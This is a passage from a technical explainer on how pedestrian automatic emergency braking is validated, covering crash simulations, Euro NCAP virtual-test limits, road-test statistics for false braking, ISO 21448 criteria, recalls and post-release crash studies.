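As a check, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted their settings to resemble those of an earlier study of 448 US crashes. Their system then avoided 34.3% of the crashes, compared with 31% in the US study. The agreement is reassuring, but simulations with similar assumptions can share the same errors. A comparison with tests of idealised right-angle crossings is more informative. Vehicles in those tests kept a constant speed, and radio-assisted braking avoided every collision. With real drivers who steered and accelerated, the best result was about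 88%.

### A pedestrian study with 61,914 scenarios

Leo and colleagues did not simply replay the 531 crashes they collected from three European databases. They used them to estimate how often different speeds and road conditions occur, then generated 61,914 scenarios. The probability of each scenario was

P(injury severity) × P(type of conflict) × P(car speed) × P(pedestrian speed) × P(road condition),

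where the second factor depends on the injury severity and the last three depend on both severity and conflict type. A database of police reports from 26 European countries supplied the weights for broad types of conflict.

The generic braking system avoided 24,081 scenarios, or 39%. After weighting the scenarios, Leo and colleagues estimated an 81.7% reduction in crash risk. The figures differ because the avoided scenarios were, on average, about seven times as common as the others. Crashes with minor injuries accounted for 66–74% of each broad conflict type, but the researchers also generated many scenarios from the much rarer severe and fatal crashes.

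The 81.7% is probably too high as a forecast for real cars. The scenarios had no parameter for an obstructed view, although obstructions are common in real crossing crashes. The simulated drivers never braked, so the system's estimated benefit includes some crashes that an attentive driver would have avoided or made less severe without it. The simulated sensor also worked as well in fog as in clear conditions. The formula treats the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the road condition as independent of one another, partly because the researchers had too few crashes to estimate how they are related.

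For the remaining collisions, Leo and colleagues used detailed computer models of an average man and woman instead of a single risk curve. The braking system reduced the risk of severe brain injury by about 20% for both the man and the woman, apparently per remaining collision. It also changed where and at what angle the car hit people, producing 5,134 distinct types of impact, compared with 3,953 without braking. A car's bonnet and windscreen therefore need testing against impacts that are rare in today's crash records.

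The choice of crashes can affect a simulation's results as much as the design of the system. Gruber (2019) ran the same pedestrian braking system on crash samples from three sources. The system avoided at least 66.2% of the crashes in Volvo's database but only 39.5% of those from GIDAS, and it did better on samples with lower average impact speeds. Both percentages depend on the sample as well as the system, so a manufacturer could make a system look better by choosing milder crashes.

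### Searching for failures

A random sample of ordinary crossings contains few difficult ones, so testers often use search methods to find failures faster. The computer runs a varied set of scenarios, uses the results to estimate where failures are likely, and chooses the next scenarios from those areas. In the crossing example, it might find that the car hits some fast pedestrians behind the parked van, then vary the pedestrian's speed and the van's position to find where the failures begin. In ASAM's example, testers add important new scenarios to the database so that later tests include them.

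The search needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* uses the lowest time to collision in a run, and labels 0.5 to 1 s as high risk and more than 2 s as free of risk. This measure suits an automated vehicle that should keep its distance, but not pedestrian AEB, which brakes at the last moment. When a car stops just short of a pedestrian, the time to collision falls almost to zero even though the system has worked. Impact speed is a better measure for pedestrian AEB, and the remaining gap can be used for runs without contact.

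The share of failures in a search is not a failure rate, because the computer deliberately chose difficult cases. Suppose that fast pedestrians behind an obstruction make up 1% of real crossings but half of 1,000 simulated runs. The car hits 200 of these 500 pedestrians and 5 of the other 500. The raw failure rate is 20.5%, but weighting each group by its share of real traffic gives

0.01 × 200/500 + 0.99 × 5/500 = 1.4%.

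More than two-thirds of that 1.4% comes from five collisions, so the estimate is very uncertain. The calculation also requires knowing how often each kind of crossing occurs and how likely the search was to choose it. Many search methods do not provide that likelihood, and if a search never tries some kinds of crossing, weighting cannot correct for the omission. A tester who needs a rate should set aside part of the budget for random sampling. Finding 200 collisions doesn't necessarily mean that the software has many faults, because they may all have the same cause.

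A search can also find errors in the simulator. If the model of the road has a bug that makes the car slide, the search will keep selecting scenarios that trigger it because they produce collisions. Testers therefore need to repeat some of the failures on a track before they change the driver assistance software.

### Comparing virtual runs with track runs

The usual way to check a simulator is to run the same concrete scenario on a track and in simulation. Track results vary between runs, so Reisgys and colleagues reserve the word "validation" for comparisons that use repeated runs and account for this variation. They call a comparison of one track run with one simulated run "plausibilization", which should come before validation.

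The researchers tried the method on emergency braking and turning assistance for Daimler trucks, using software-in-the-loop simulation. A virtual run had to give the same pass and fail results as the track run, including whether the truck warned, braked and avoided a collision. The paths of the truck and the other road user also had to be similar in both runs, as did the truck's speed and heading. The researchers based the allowed differences on how much repeated track runs differed from each other.

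When the truck drove at motorway speed towards a stationary car, the simulation matched three of the five track runs. The researchers then added an error to the simulated distance sensor, which made the simulated truck brake earlier. The pass and fail results still matched all five track runs, but the path measure exceeded its limit each time. A simulator with a faulty sensor model can therefore give the right pass and fail results, and the fault may change a result only in a harder test.

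In another test, the truck turned right across the path of a pedestrian. The simulated truck braked, but the real truck failed to brake in one of three track runs, and its driver had to intervene. Reisgys and colleagues ran each virtual scenario only once because the simulator gave almost the same result every time. A simulator like this can't show that a truck brakes inconsistently unless engineers add realistic variation to its inputs.

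The limits for this test were also loose. The path limit was 6.7 m, compared with 2.4 m for the stationary car, partly because there were only three track runs and the researchers included the one in which the driver braked. When track runs are few or inconsistent, the permitted error grows and a poor simulator passes more easily. Manufacturers should therefore publish the limits with the results.

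Analysts can also compare a simulator's results with real crashes. The US transport department (US DOT, 2016) describes a study in which researchers simulated German pedestrian crashes and compared the predicted injuries with the actual ones before adding brake assistance to the simulation. This checks the reconstruction and the injury model but can't check the simulated braking system, because the real cars did not have it.

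### Euro NCAP's rules for virtual results

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) sets the conditions under which manufacturers may use simulation to predict their test results. The manufacturer first compares its simulator with its own track tests. Later, its virtual data must also agree with the track results for the cells that Euro NCAP checks at random. In version 1.00, the limits for crossing scenarios were still provisional:

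| Quantity | Permitted difference or minimum score | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision when braking begins | ±0.25 s | Standard range |
| Time to collision at the warning | ±0.5 s | Standard range |
| Impact speed | ±1 m/s (3.6 km/h) | Standard range |
| Similarity of the deceleration curves, from 0 to 1 | At least 0.5 | Standard and extended range |

How strict these limits are depends on the situation. In the stopping example, a car that begins braking 0.25 s too late from 50 km/h hits the pedestrian at 28 km/h, so a simulation that wrongly predicted a stop would meet the timing limit but fail on impact speed. If the car has enough room to stop either way, the impact speed is zero in both cases, so an error of 0.25 s is acceptable. In the extended range, Euro NCAP compares only the deceleration curves, after shifting them so that braking starts at the same moment. A simulated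 car could therefore brake far too early or too late and the simulation would still qualify.

At least 75% of the track tests in each group of scenarios must meet the limits. The crossing group includes cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. If a manufacturer used simulation for all of them and claimed points throughout, there would be 59 track tests under the current test plan, of which 14 could miss the limits. Ten of the 59 involve the child behind parked cars, so a simulator could miss the limits in all ten and still qualify, although the manufacturer would lose points for wrong colours. The manufacturer's initial comparison for crossings mainly uses the unobstructed adult from the near side and includes the obstructed child only "for monitoring purposes".

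The rules also allow "perfect perception", meaning that the software may recognise every object as soon as the real sensors would classify it under ideal conditions. The virtual sensors must still have the same position, range and field of view as the real ones. The simulation therefore tests whether the car has enough time and braking power, but not whether its camera would miss a pedestrian. For this reason, Euro NCAP does not accept virtual results as evidence about the effects of rain, glare or clothing.

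China's planned rule on automatic braking may also let manufacturers use simulation for up to 67% of the test cases if they show that the simulation is accurate (Driving Vision News, 2026). The same report quotes Ansys, which sells simulation software, as claiming 97% accuracy for tools that apply to radar. Readers can't judge that figure without knowing what Ansys measured and under what conditions.

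### Why brakes are easier to model than cameras and people

A braking model needs only a few quantities, such as the brake delay, the car's mass and the tyres' grip, all of which engineers can measure. They can then compare the predicted and actual speed throughout a stop. If the model is accurate at 40 and 60 km/h on a dry road, it will probably be accurate at 50 km/h too, because braking distance changes smoothly with speed. It could still be wrong on ice or with worn tyres if nobody checked it under those conditions.

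Camera recognition does not change smoothly in this way. A simulator with perfect perception would not have predicted the effect of the traffic cones in the trials that Palao and colleagues report. One with artificial images might have predicted it, but only if the images reproduced whatever interfered with recognition, and images that look realistic to an engineer may not do so. To model reflective workwear, for instance, a simulator would need to reproduce how the strips return headlight beams and how the camera responds to very bright spots.

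Engineers can check artificial images by recreating a recorded scene in the simulator and comparing what the software detects in the real and simulated frames. Close agreement for an adult in dark clothing would be weak evidence about a child in a reflective jacket, so each new combination of clothing, light and weather may need its own comparison. Those comparisons require real recordings, which are scarcest for the unusual situations where a simulator would be most useful.

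Models of how people behave can distort results by making road users too cautious or not cautious enough. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a study of cars following one another, first used a standard driver model that kept such large gaps that no collisions occurred, and had to include more aggressive drivers to get realistic risks. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that simulated road users in two crash-generating programs hardly braked or swerved before impact, unlike people in real crashes.

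Simulated pedestrians often walk at a constant speed and ignore the car, as they did in the study by Leo and colleagues. This assumption is reasonable in a replayed crash until the car brakes, because the real pedestrian did not avoid the collision. Nobody knows how that person would have reacted to the braking. In the worked example, the pedestrian running at 10 km/h avoids being hit only by continuing to run. If the sound of braking makes the pedestrian freeze in front of the car, the system no longer prevents the collision. Roadside cameras can show how people behave as they approach a kerb, but they rarely record anyone responding to an emergency stop a few metres away, and researchers cannot safely stage one with volunteers.

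## Driving on public roads to measure false braking, and deciding to release

A simulated street contains only what an engineer has put there, and a test track contains even less, so manufacturers have to drive on public roads to measure false braking. They must then decide whether false braking is rare enough, and braking for pedestrians reliable enough, to sell the system.

### Why the driving has to be long and varied

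Drivers often encounter pedestrians, and a system has to handle nearly all of these encounters without braking. The Indianapolis dashboard-camera study found a potential conflict with a pedestrian about every 1,100 km. To keep false braking below once per million kilometres, a system must therefore brake wrongly in fewer than one in about 900 such encounters. Posters, shadows and stray radar reflections can also trigger braking when no pedestrian is near.

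The driving also has to include many kinds of places. In a narrow old street, people walk within half a metre of passing cars. In the stopping example, the system had to brake at 50 km/h for someone 0.59 m from the car's path, so in such a street it must distinguish people about to step out from people walking past. At a crowded bus stop, the software can confuse people who pass in front of one another. Winter brings bulky coats, umbrellas and long shadows. People in some cities wait on the pavement, while in others they step into the road and let cars pass in front of them.

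Volvo prepared the system that Coelingh and colleagues described by sending test cars around the world, including to Copenhagen. Volvo's safety adviser Thomas Broberg, quoted by Automotive Fleet, said the cars drove more than 500,000 km in total and that engineers also used the data in simulations. Volvo Cars said it used the driving to train the system on how pedestrians look and move in different countries.

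*Volvo in another safety demo blunder* reports that, after a demonstration with a dummy went wrong, Volvo's Tisell defended the decision to accept some missed braking. He called the system 90% accurate and said that a version tuned to 100% would also stop for a plastic bag blowing across the road.

### Test fleets, replay and silent running

A test fleet consists of cars with extra recording equipment, usually driven by employees. Fifty cars that each drive 250 km a day for 240 days cover three million kilometres in a year. The manufacturer can choose the routes and store everything the sensors record, but a year is a long time in a development programme, and the software will change before the driving ends.

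Engineers can then replay the recordings through each new version of the software. Once the new software brakes, the recording no longer matches what would happen on the road, but by then the engineers know which event to examine. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn that replay works only while the hardware stays the same. A new camera, a different mounting position or even another car's vibration can change what the software detects. Old recordings also become less representative as traffic changes.

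In silent running, also called shadow mode, new software runs in customers' cars without control of the brakes. Whenever the software would have braked, the car stores the event for review. This method covers large distances cheaply, on the roads customers use. Silent running cannot show how the driver, or the driver behind, would react to an unnecessary stop.

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has published an unusually detailed account of this process. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, describe a braking system that learned when to brake from recorded driving. It covers vehicles as well as pedestrians. Before release, they tested it on a track and replayed 2,000 recorded accidents and 6,000 harmless but misleading situations. Their score for the harmless set measures how much speed the car lost unnecessarily:

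| Version | Score | Equivalent number of full stops in 6,000 harmless situations |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 96.23 | 226 |
| Trained only on labelled examples, many of them hazardous | 92.70 | 438 |
| Also trained on 100 million snippets of ordinary driving | 97.67 | 140 |

The version trained mostly on selected events braked unnecessarily about twice as often as the old rules. Adding ordinary driving to the training data, along with safeguards against wrong labels, reduced unnecessary braking to below the level of the old rules.

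Li Auto then ran the software for 10 million km without letting it brake. Specialists reviewed every event in which it would have braked and found more than 100 justified activations for each false one. The company then enabled braking in hundreds of thousands of cars, which drove more than a billion km in six months.

The 100:1 ratio does not show how often a driver would experience false braking. If the software made 1,000 justified activations in the 10 million km, it made fewer than 10 false ones, or less than one per million kilometres. With 10,000 justified activations, it could have made almost 100 false ones. A system that brakes more readily could improve its ratio while braking wrongly more often per kilometre.

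Wang and colleagues also report that cars travelled 35% farther between accidents than with the old rules, which means 26% fewer accidents per kilometre. They withhold the counts and do not explain how they matched the two groups of cars, so this result is hard to assess.

### Deciding which stops were false

Reviewers often cannot tell whether braking was necessary. If a pedestrian stops at the kerb just after the software would have braked, reviewers may disagree about whether that braking would have been false or sensible. If the driver brakes, it can also be unclear whether there would otherwise have been a collision.

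In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) distinguish three definitions of necessary braking: the driver would want it, the situation is dangerous, or a collision would otherwise occur. They ran a simple braking program on drone recordings of traffic and asked three people with a background in automotive engineering to judge its interventions. All three gave the same answer in 73% of the 204 usable cases. The reviewers saw the traffic only from above, so people with video from the car might agree more often.

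Betschinske and Peters also tried a fixed rule. They calculated how the car would have continued along its recorded path if the driver had not reacted, leaving the other road user's movement unchanged. They counted the braking as justified if the two would have collided and as false otherwise, even if the car would have missed a pedestrian by a few centimetres. Under this rule, 36 interventions were justified and 168 were false. But in 18 of the 36, a tiny change in speed would have prevented the collision, so some reviewers doubted that an emergency stop was necessary.

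A fixed rule at least lets a manufacturer compare software versions consistently. Software can also search the recordings for possible false braking events before anyone reviews them. Gong and Wang (2026) did this in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* with data from city buses, where harsh braking also affects the passengers.

### Three million kilometres without false braking

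Suppose a system brakes wrongly at an average rate of r times per kilometre, and that each event is independent of the others. The chance of no false braking in n kilometres is

e^(−r·n).

If false braking occurs at a rate of 3/n per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without an event is e⁻³, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make that chance smaller, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate for a fleet that drives n kilometres without false braking. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million kilometres, the fleet must drive about three million kilometres without an event.

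If the finished software had covered all of Volvo's 500,000 km without false braking, the upper bound on its false-braking rate would have been six per million kilometres. But Volvo used the driving to train the system, so it could not also serve as an independent test.

A plan can allow for some events. If it permits k of them, the required distance follows from

Σ e^(−λ)·λⁱ/i! = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

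where λ = r·n is the expected number of events at the highest acceptable rate. The table gives the distance for a limit of one false braking per million kilometres. The last column gives the chance that a good system, with half the permitted rate, passes.

| Events allowed | Distance needed | Chance that the good system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million km | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 million km | 31% |
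| 2 | 6.3 million km | 39% |
| 5 | 10.5 million km | 57% |
| 10 | 17.0 million km | 77% |

The shortest test would reject this good system almost four times out of five. A manufacturer that wants to pass on the first attempt must either drive much farther or build a system far better than its own limit requires.

The manufacturer must also decide in advance how many false braking events the test will allow. Suppose engineers plan for zero events in 3.0 million km, see one, and extend the test to 4.7 million km. A system exactly at the limit now has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that chance more. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require a new test after a failure, unless the manufacturer planned from the start to use a sequential test, which allows repeated looks at the data.

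### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes that each kilometre is an independent sample of customers' driving. This assumption fails if a fleet drives the same 100 km loop 30,000 times. Suppose that one kilometre of street in every 1,000 has something beside it, such as a statue, that always makes the car brake. The loop has a 90% chance of containing no such place. If it contains none, the fleet would record three million kilometres without false braking, while customers would experience it every 1,000 km on average.

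Large fleets driven by customers have less of this problem, but their driving can still lack variety. If 200,000 cars each drive 30 km a day, they cover 10 million km in under two days, all in one season.

The mix of roads can matter more than the distance driven. The simple program that Betschinske and Peters tested produced 169 of the interventions they evaluated in 602 km of driving at junctions, or one every 3.6 km. It produced 14 in about 21,000 km around motorway exits and none in 36,000 km on other stretches of motorway. These counts include justified braking and partial braking, but they show that a poor system could easily look excellent if the test fleet drives mostly on motorways.

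Even a representative mix may include too little of the hardest driving. If crowded city streets account for 5% of customers' kilometres, three million representative kilometres include only 150,000 km of them. If no false braking occurs there, the upper bound on the false-braking rate for those streets is still 20 per million kilometres. Manufacturers can send more cars to difficult streets and give those kilometres less weight in the overall estimate. Betschinske and colleagues found no published case of anyone correcting road-test results this way, partly because so many features of a route can affect the system.

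Strictly speaking, the distance already driven no longer counts once the software changes. Replaying the recorded drives through the new software can recover much of it. But if engineers adjust a threshold until the software no longer brakes falsely on those recordings, the recordings are no longer a fair test. Engineers therefore need to set some recordings aside until the software is final.

Review errors also weaken the result. If reviewers wrongly accept one in three false stops as justified, n kilometres with no recorded false stops support an upper bound of 4.5/n false stops per kilometre, instead of 3/n.

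### Why road driving cannot establish the benefit

Collisions with pedestrians are much rarer than one per million kilometres. Yanagisawa and colleagues counted about 311,000 pedestrians hit by US light vehicles from 2005 to 2009, of whom 17,697 died. US light vehicles drove roughly 4.3 trillion km a year, so they hit about one pedestrian per 70 million km and killed about one per 1.2 billion km.

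By the same formula, a manufacturer would need 210 million km without hitting a pedestrian to show that its cars do better than this average. A system that halved the number of collisions would have a 22% chance of driving that far without one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction, the manufacturer would need about 90 expected collisions, or 6.3 billion km, which the fleet of 50 cars would take 2,100 years to drive. Detecting the same reduction in deaths, with the same chance of success, would take about 110 billion km.

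Even at these distances, test drivers would distort the result, because they are attentive and would brake before most collisions. Li Auto's billion kilometres would include about 14 pedestrian collisions at the US rate, too few to distinguish a 25% improvement from chance.

Volvo's 500,000 km would have included 0.007. Lindman and colleagues therefore estimated the system's benefit by simulating reconstructed crashes. Before release, a manufacturer has to estimate the benefit from simulation and track tests, and can use road driving mainly to measure false braking.

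### Setting an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448

An acceptance criterion is the failure rate or risk level that a manufacturer sets in advance as good enough for release. ISO 21448 is the international standard on harm caused by a system that has no broken parts but misjudges a situation. It requires the manufacturer to identify possible hazards, set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, look for the conditions that trigger mistakes, test known and unknown situations, and monitor the system after release.

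The standard includes an emergency-braking example, which Betschinske and colleagues develop. The hazard is that a car brakes for no reason and another car hits it from behind. The example requires false braking to be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The benchmark is

B = M/A,

where M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions. To be cautious, the analyst uses a high estimate of M and a low estimate of A, and can add a safety factor.

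Suppose cars in a country drive 600 billion km a year and drivers cause 300,000 rear-end collisions, or one per two million km. To show with 95% confidence that false braking is less frequent than these collisions, the manufacturer must drive 6.0 million km without false braking. The ISO example uses 67% confidence, which reduces the distance to 2.2 million km, while 99% raises it to 9.2 million km. The standard does not prescribe a confidence level, so the manufacturer's choice can change the distance by a factor of four.

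Whether to account for the probability that false braking leads to harm matters even more. Most false braking does not cause a collision, so the standard lets a manufacturer divide the acceptable rate of harm by that probability. If another car is close behind in one in five cases of false braking, and its driver fails to stop in one in ten of those, then one false braking in 50 causes a collision. The limit becomes one false braking per 40,000 km, and driving 120,000 km without false braking is enough to show that the system meets it.

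That criterion may be defensible for rear-end collisions, but it would be a poor basis for a product. A million cars, each driving 13,000 km a year, would make 325,000 unnecessary emergency stops in that time. Many owners would complain, or switch the system off and lose its protection. A manufacturer needs a separate limit based on what drivers will tolerate.

Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed ways to shorten road tests. In one, engineers count a more frequent precursor, such as every false prediction of a collision, and multiply its rate by the share that leads to braking. If a system made 100 false predictions per million kilometres and braked after one in 200 of them, it would brake falsely 0.5 times per million kilometres. Engineers can measure the rate of false predictions quickly, but they still need a lot of data to estimate the share that leads to braking. That data might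 come from earlier models, which may behave differently. In another method, extreme value analysis, engineers record how close the system came to braking falsely and extrapolate to estimate how often it would do so, much as hydrologists estimate the frequency of rare floods.

Bayesian methods combine the test results with an initial assumption about the rate. Assuming that all rates are equally plausible gives the familiar three million kilometres. A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to low rates and requires only 1.9 million. The distance is shorter because of the assumption, not because the evidence is better, so Betschinske and colleagues recommend the neutral assumption unless there is a sound reason to choose another. They found that no method can fully replace road driving.

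### Euro NCAP's false-braking dossier

If a car travelling at 40 km/h or more brakes and slows by more than 35 km/h in a Euro NCAP test, the manufacturer must submit a dossier showing that the system is balanced to keep false braking rare on real roads. This applies to any car that stops for the dummy from 40 km/h, but would just have excluded the 2010 Volvo system, which could reduce speed by 35 km/h. Euro NCAP may check the manufacturer's claim by testing situations where the car should not brake.

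Euro NCAP's requirement for a "low" rate of false braking addresses the incentive to win points by braking at the slightest sign of danger. But the requirement gives no figure for "low", and each manufacturer can use its own definition of false braking and its own mix of roads. To make dossiers comparable, Euro NCAP would have to ask for the distance driven on each type of road, the software version, the number of activations and the rule for classifying them.

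### The Hyundai recall of 2026

In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson SUVs and Santa Cruz pickups of model years 2025 and 2026 in the US (NHTSA, 2026) because camera software could make them brake too early and unexpectedly. Hyundai had received 376 reports between October 2024 and April 2026 (Fox Business, *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking*, 2026). These included four crashes in which another vehicle hit a Hyundai from behind, and four injuries (Consumer Reports, 2026). The recall concerns forward braking in general, not braking for pedestrians in particular.

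In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, Hyundai attributed the problem to conservative tuning rather than a broken part, saying the tuning made the system react to objects ahead earlier than drivers expected. Before the system went on sale, testers must have missed these situations, judged the braking justified, or found it rare enough to accept. Reviewers who ask only whether a situation looked critical risk judging the braking justified when a driver who was already about to brake or steer would experience it as false.

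A rough calculation shows that a road test could easily have missed the problem. If the recalled cars had driven an average of 10,000 km each, Hyundai received one report per 11 million km. At that rate, a test of three million kilometres would have had a 23% chance of including at least one event of the kind owners reported. If owners reported only one event in ten, the chance rises to 93%, and a test of that length would probably have found the problem, provided the reviewers recognised the event as false braking.

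On the same assumption, owners reported about one crash per billion kilometres, or about 1/500 of the limit of one per two million kilometres in the ISO-style example. Owners probably did not report every crash, but a manufacturer can meet a criterion based on human rear-end collisions and still face a recall.

NHTSA closed its investigation of "phantom braking" in Teslas in June 2026, more than four years after opening it, even though its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 reports. The investigation covered 695,000 vehicles by then, and the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

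### Combining the evidence in a release decision

A car that never brakes would pass any road test for false braking. Road results therefore mean something only alongside track and simulation results for the same software version. A manufacturer might set these conditions for release:

| Question | Main evidence | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Does the car meet the law? | Repeated track runs | A failed test, or a margin smaller than the variation between runs |
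| Does it brake for pedestrians? | Track tests with varied light, clothing and paths; simulated crashes | A forecast benefit below the target, or repeated failure with a common type of pedestrian |
| How often does it brake wrongly? | Test fleet, replay and silent running | A 95% upper bound above the acceptance criterion |
| Do engineers understand the failures they found? | Investigation of each event and a retest after each fix | A serious event without an explanation |

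Developers of a system that meets all four conditions must still choose how early it should brake. Suppose the system is meant for a million cars that together drive 13 billion km a year. At the US rate, their drivers would hit about 186 pedestrians a year without it. If version A prevents 40% of these collisions and brakes wrongly 0.2 times per million kilometres, while version B prevents 50% and brakes wrongly once per million kilometres, version B would spare another 19 pedestrians a year but brake wrongly 10,400 more times. If one in 100 of those errors caused a rear-end collision, close to the share in the Hyundai reports, version B would also cause 104 more rear-end collisions a year.

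Version B may still be better, because a car does far more harm to a pedestrian than to people in another car at the same speed. But the people who bear the extra risk are different from those who benefit, and the manufacturer has to make that judgement openly rather than leave it implicit in a threshold. The data are also weak, because in three million kilometres engineers would expect 0.6 false stops from version A and three from version B, so a single false stop would be compatible with either.

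Releasing the software in stages limits the harm from a wrong decision. A million cars drive about 36 million km a day, twelve times the distance of the three-million-kilometre test, so a fault could affect many drivers before anyone had analysed the first report. If the manufacturer enables the software in 10,000 cars first, those cars cover three million kilometres in just over a week, and engineers can still stop the rollout before the software reaches the rest.

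A remote update can also fix such a fault in every car much sooner than dealership repairs can. In April 2024, General Motors began notifying owners of a recall for unexpected emergency braking. Two years later, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026), 51,920 of the 55,755 vehicles had received the repair, leaving almost 4,000 unrepaired.

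## Comparing the forecasts with crashes after release

The crash records collected so far show that braking systems already on sale protect pedestrians, but much less than most simulations predicted.

### From a track result to lives saved

NHTSA expected FMVSS 127 to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. These totals include the benefit of braking for other vehicles. Even if all 362 people saved were pedestrians, they would equal only 6% of the 6,272 pedestrians who died in US traffic in 2019.

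An estimate like this combines crash records with track results. In the following example, only the figures in the first step come from NHTSA:

1. Count the deaths that the system could affect. The front of a light vehicle struck 65% of the 6,272 pedestrians, or about 4,077.
2. Remove crashes in which the system would not act, for example because the car was going too fast. If 60% remain, that leaves 2,446 deaths.
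3. Use track results to estimate how much more slowly cars would hit people, and a risk curve to convert this into deaths. If the average risk halves, 1,223 people survive.
4. Subtract those whom existing systems would have saved without the rule. If that is three-quarters of them, the rule itself saves 306.

If existing systems would have saved only half of the 1,223, the rule would save 612. A low forecast for a rule therefore doesn't mean that the technology has little effect. The third step also assumes that cars brake for people on the road as they do for dummies on the track. Researchers can check this assumption against crash records.

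*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) cites a forecast by Haus, Sherony and Gabler (2019), who simulated US pedestrian crashes and predicted that automatic emergency braking would cut the risk of death by 84–87% and the risk of serious injury by 83–87%. The simulated systems did better when they braked earlier and had a shorter delay.

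Such results are easy to achieve in a simulation if the car brakes very early. A car that starts full braking at 9 m/s², without delay, 1.5 s before the predicted impact can stop in time from 97 km/h. But at that moment, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h towards the centre of the path of a 1.8 m wide car is still 1.2 m outside that path and could easily stop. A system tuned this way would therefore often brake unnecessarily.

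Lindman and colleagues, who modelled the limits of Volvo's early system, predicted a much smaller benefit of 24% fewer deaths.

### Comparing cars with and without the system

Raw counts of pedestrian crashes can be misleading because one group of cars may drive farther or spend more time in cities than another. To address this, Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, chose models on which pedestrian AEB was optional, so that the cars with and without it were otherwise similar. She compared their crashes per insured vehicle-year and also used induced exposure, in which a different type of crash serves as a stand-in for the amount of driving.

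The usual choice is a crash in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. Cars that spend more time in traffic have more of these crashes, but the ability to brake for pedestrians should hardly affect them. In the Swedish data of Amin and colleagues, cars with pedestrian AEB hit 438 pedestrians and were struck from behind 1,361 times. For cars without it, the figures were 1,690 and 4,206. The comparison is

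(438 / 1,361) / (1,690 / 4,206) = 0.322 / 0.402 = 0.80,

which means that cars with the system hit about 20% fewer pedestrians than expected.

This calculation doesn't adjust for differences between the drivers or the ages of the cars, and both can matter a great deal. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA share data, has the largest collection of such crashes. It covers 98 million US vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023, from nine manufacturers, and police reports from 16 states. The same calculation gives a reduction of 26% when applied to the counts in PARTS (2025). After adjusting for driver age, lighting, speed limit, type of vehicle, model year and other factors, PARTS estimated a reduction of only 9%.

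Part of the reason is that newer cars tend to have fewer crashes of all kinds and are also more likely to have the system. Few recent cars lack it, so it is hard to separate the effect of the system from the effect of the car being newer in the regression. PARTS therefore subtracts an extra correction for cars from 2020 onwards. The Swedish figure of 20% has no such correction and may be too high.

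### Results from the US and Sweden

Cicchino's study was the first to cover many manufacturers. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), the study included nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving 2017–2020 model-year cars and accounted for headlight quality and the drivers' age and gender. Cars with the system had 25–27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29–30% fewer that caused an injury. For serious and fatal injuries, the two methods gave reductions of 3% and 21%, neither statistically significant.

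Amin and colleagues used data on 2,160 pedestrian collisions in Sweden from 2012 to 2022. The table shows how the estimated reduction in crashes varied with conditions in the two studies. The Swedish figures include 95% margins, and the detailed US figures come from about 650 of the crashes in the US study.

| Condition | Cicchino, US | Amin and colleagues, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 25–27% | 20% ± 10 |
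| Daylight | 32% | 20% ± 12 |
| Darkness | 33% with artificial light (including dawn and dusk), none without | 17% ± 18 |
| Lower speed limits | 32% up to 25 mph (40 km/h), 34% at 30–35 mph | 20% ± 13 up to 50 km/h |
| Higher speed limits | None at 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | 20% ± 29 at 60–120 km/h |
| Turning or junctions | None while the car was turning | 34% ± 16 at junctions |
| Rain, fog or snow | – | 34% ± 21 |

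In the Swedish results, the reduction was twice as large in bad weather as in good visibility, where it was 17%. The difference is probably mostly chance, because the margins of error overlap and cars with the system accounted for only 64 of the bad-weather crashes. Poor results in fog on ADAC's test course also make a real advantage in bad weather hard to believe.

Cicchino's result for unlit roads would help explain why the systems prevent a smaller share of deaths than of crashes. In 2020, about 36% of fatal US pedestrian crashes happened in the dark without street lighting, compared with 14% of pedestrian crashes of all severities. A system that prevented no crashes on dark, unlit roads and a third of the others would prevent about 29% of all pedestrian crashes but only 21% of fatal ones.

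But the evidence for zero benefit on unlit roads is weak. If 14% of the 650 crashes happened there, the estimate rests on only about 90 crashes. If those were split evenly between cars with and without the system, the 95% interval around zero would run from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about half. In Sweden, Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall also found little or no effect in darkness in *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems* (2023), but their later study, with more crashes, suggests there may be an effect.

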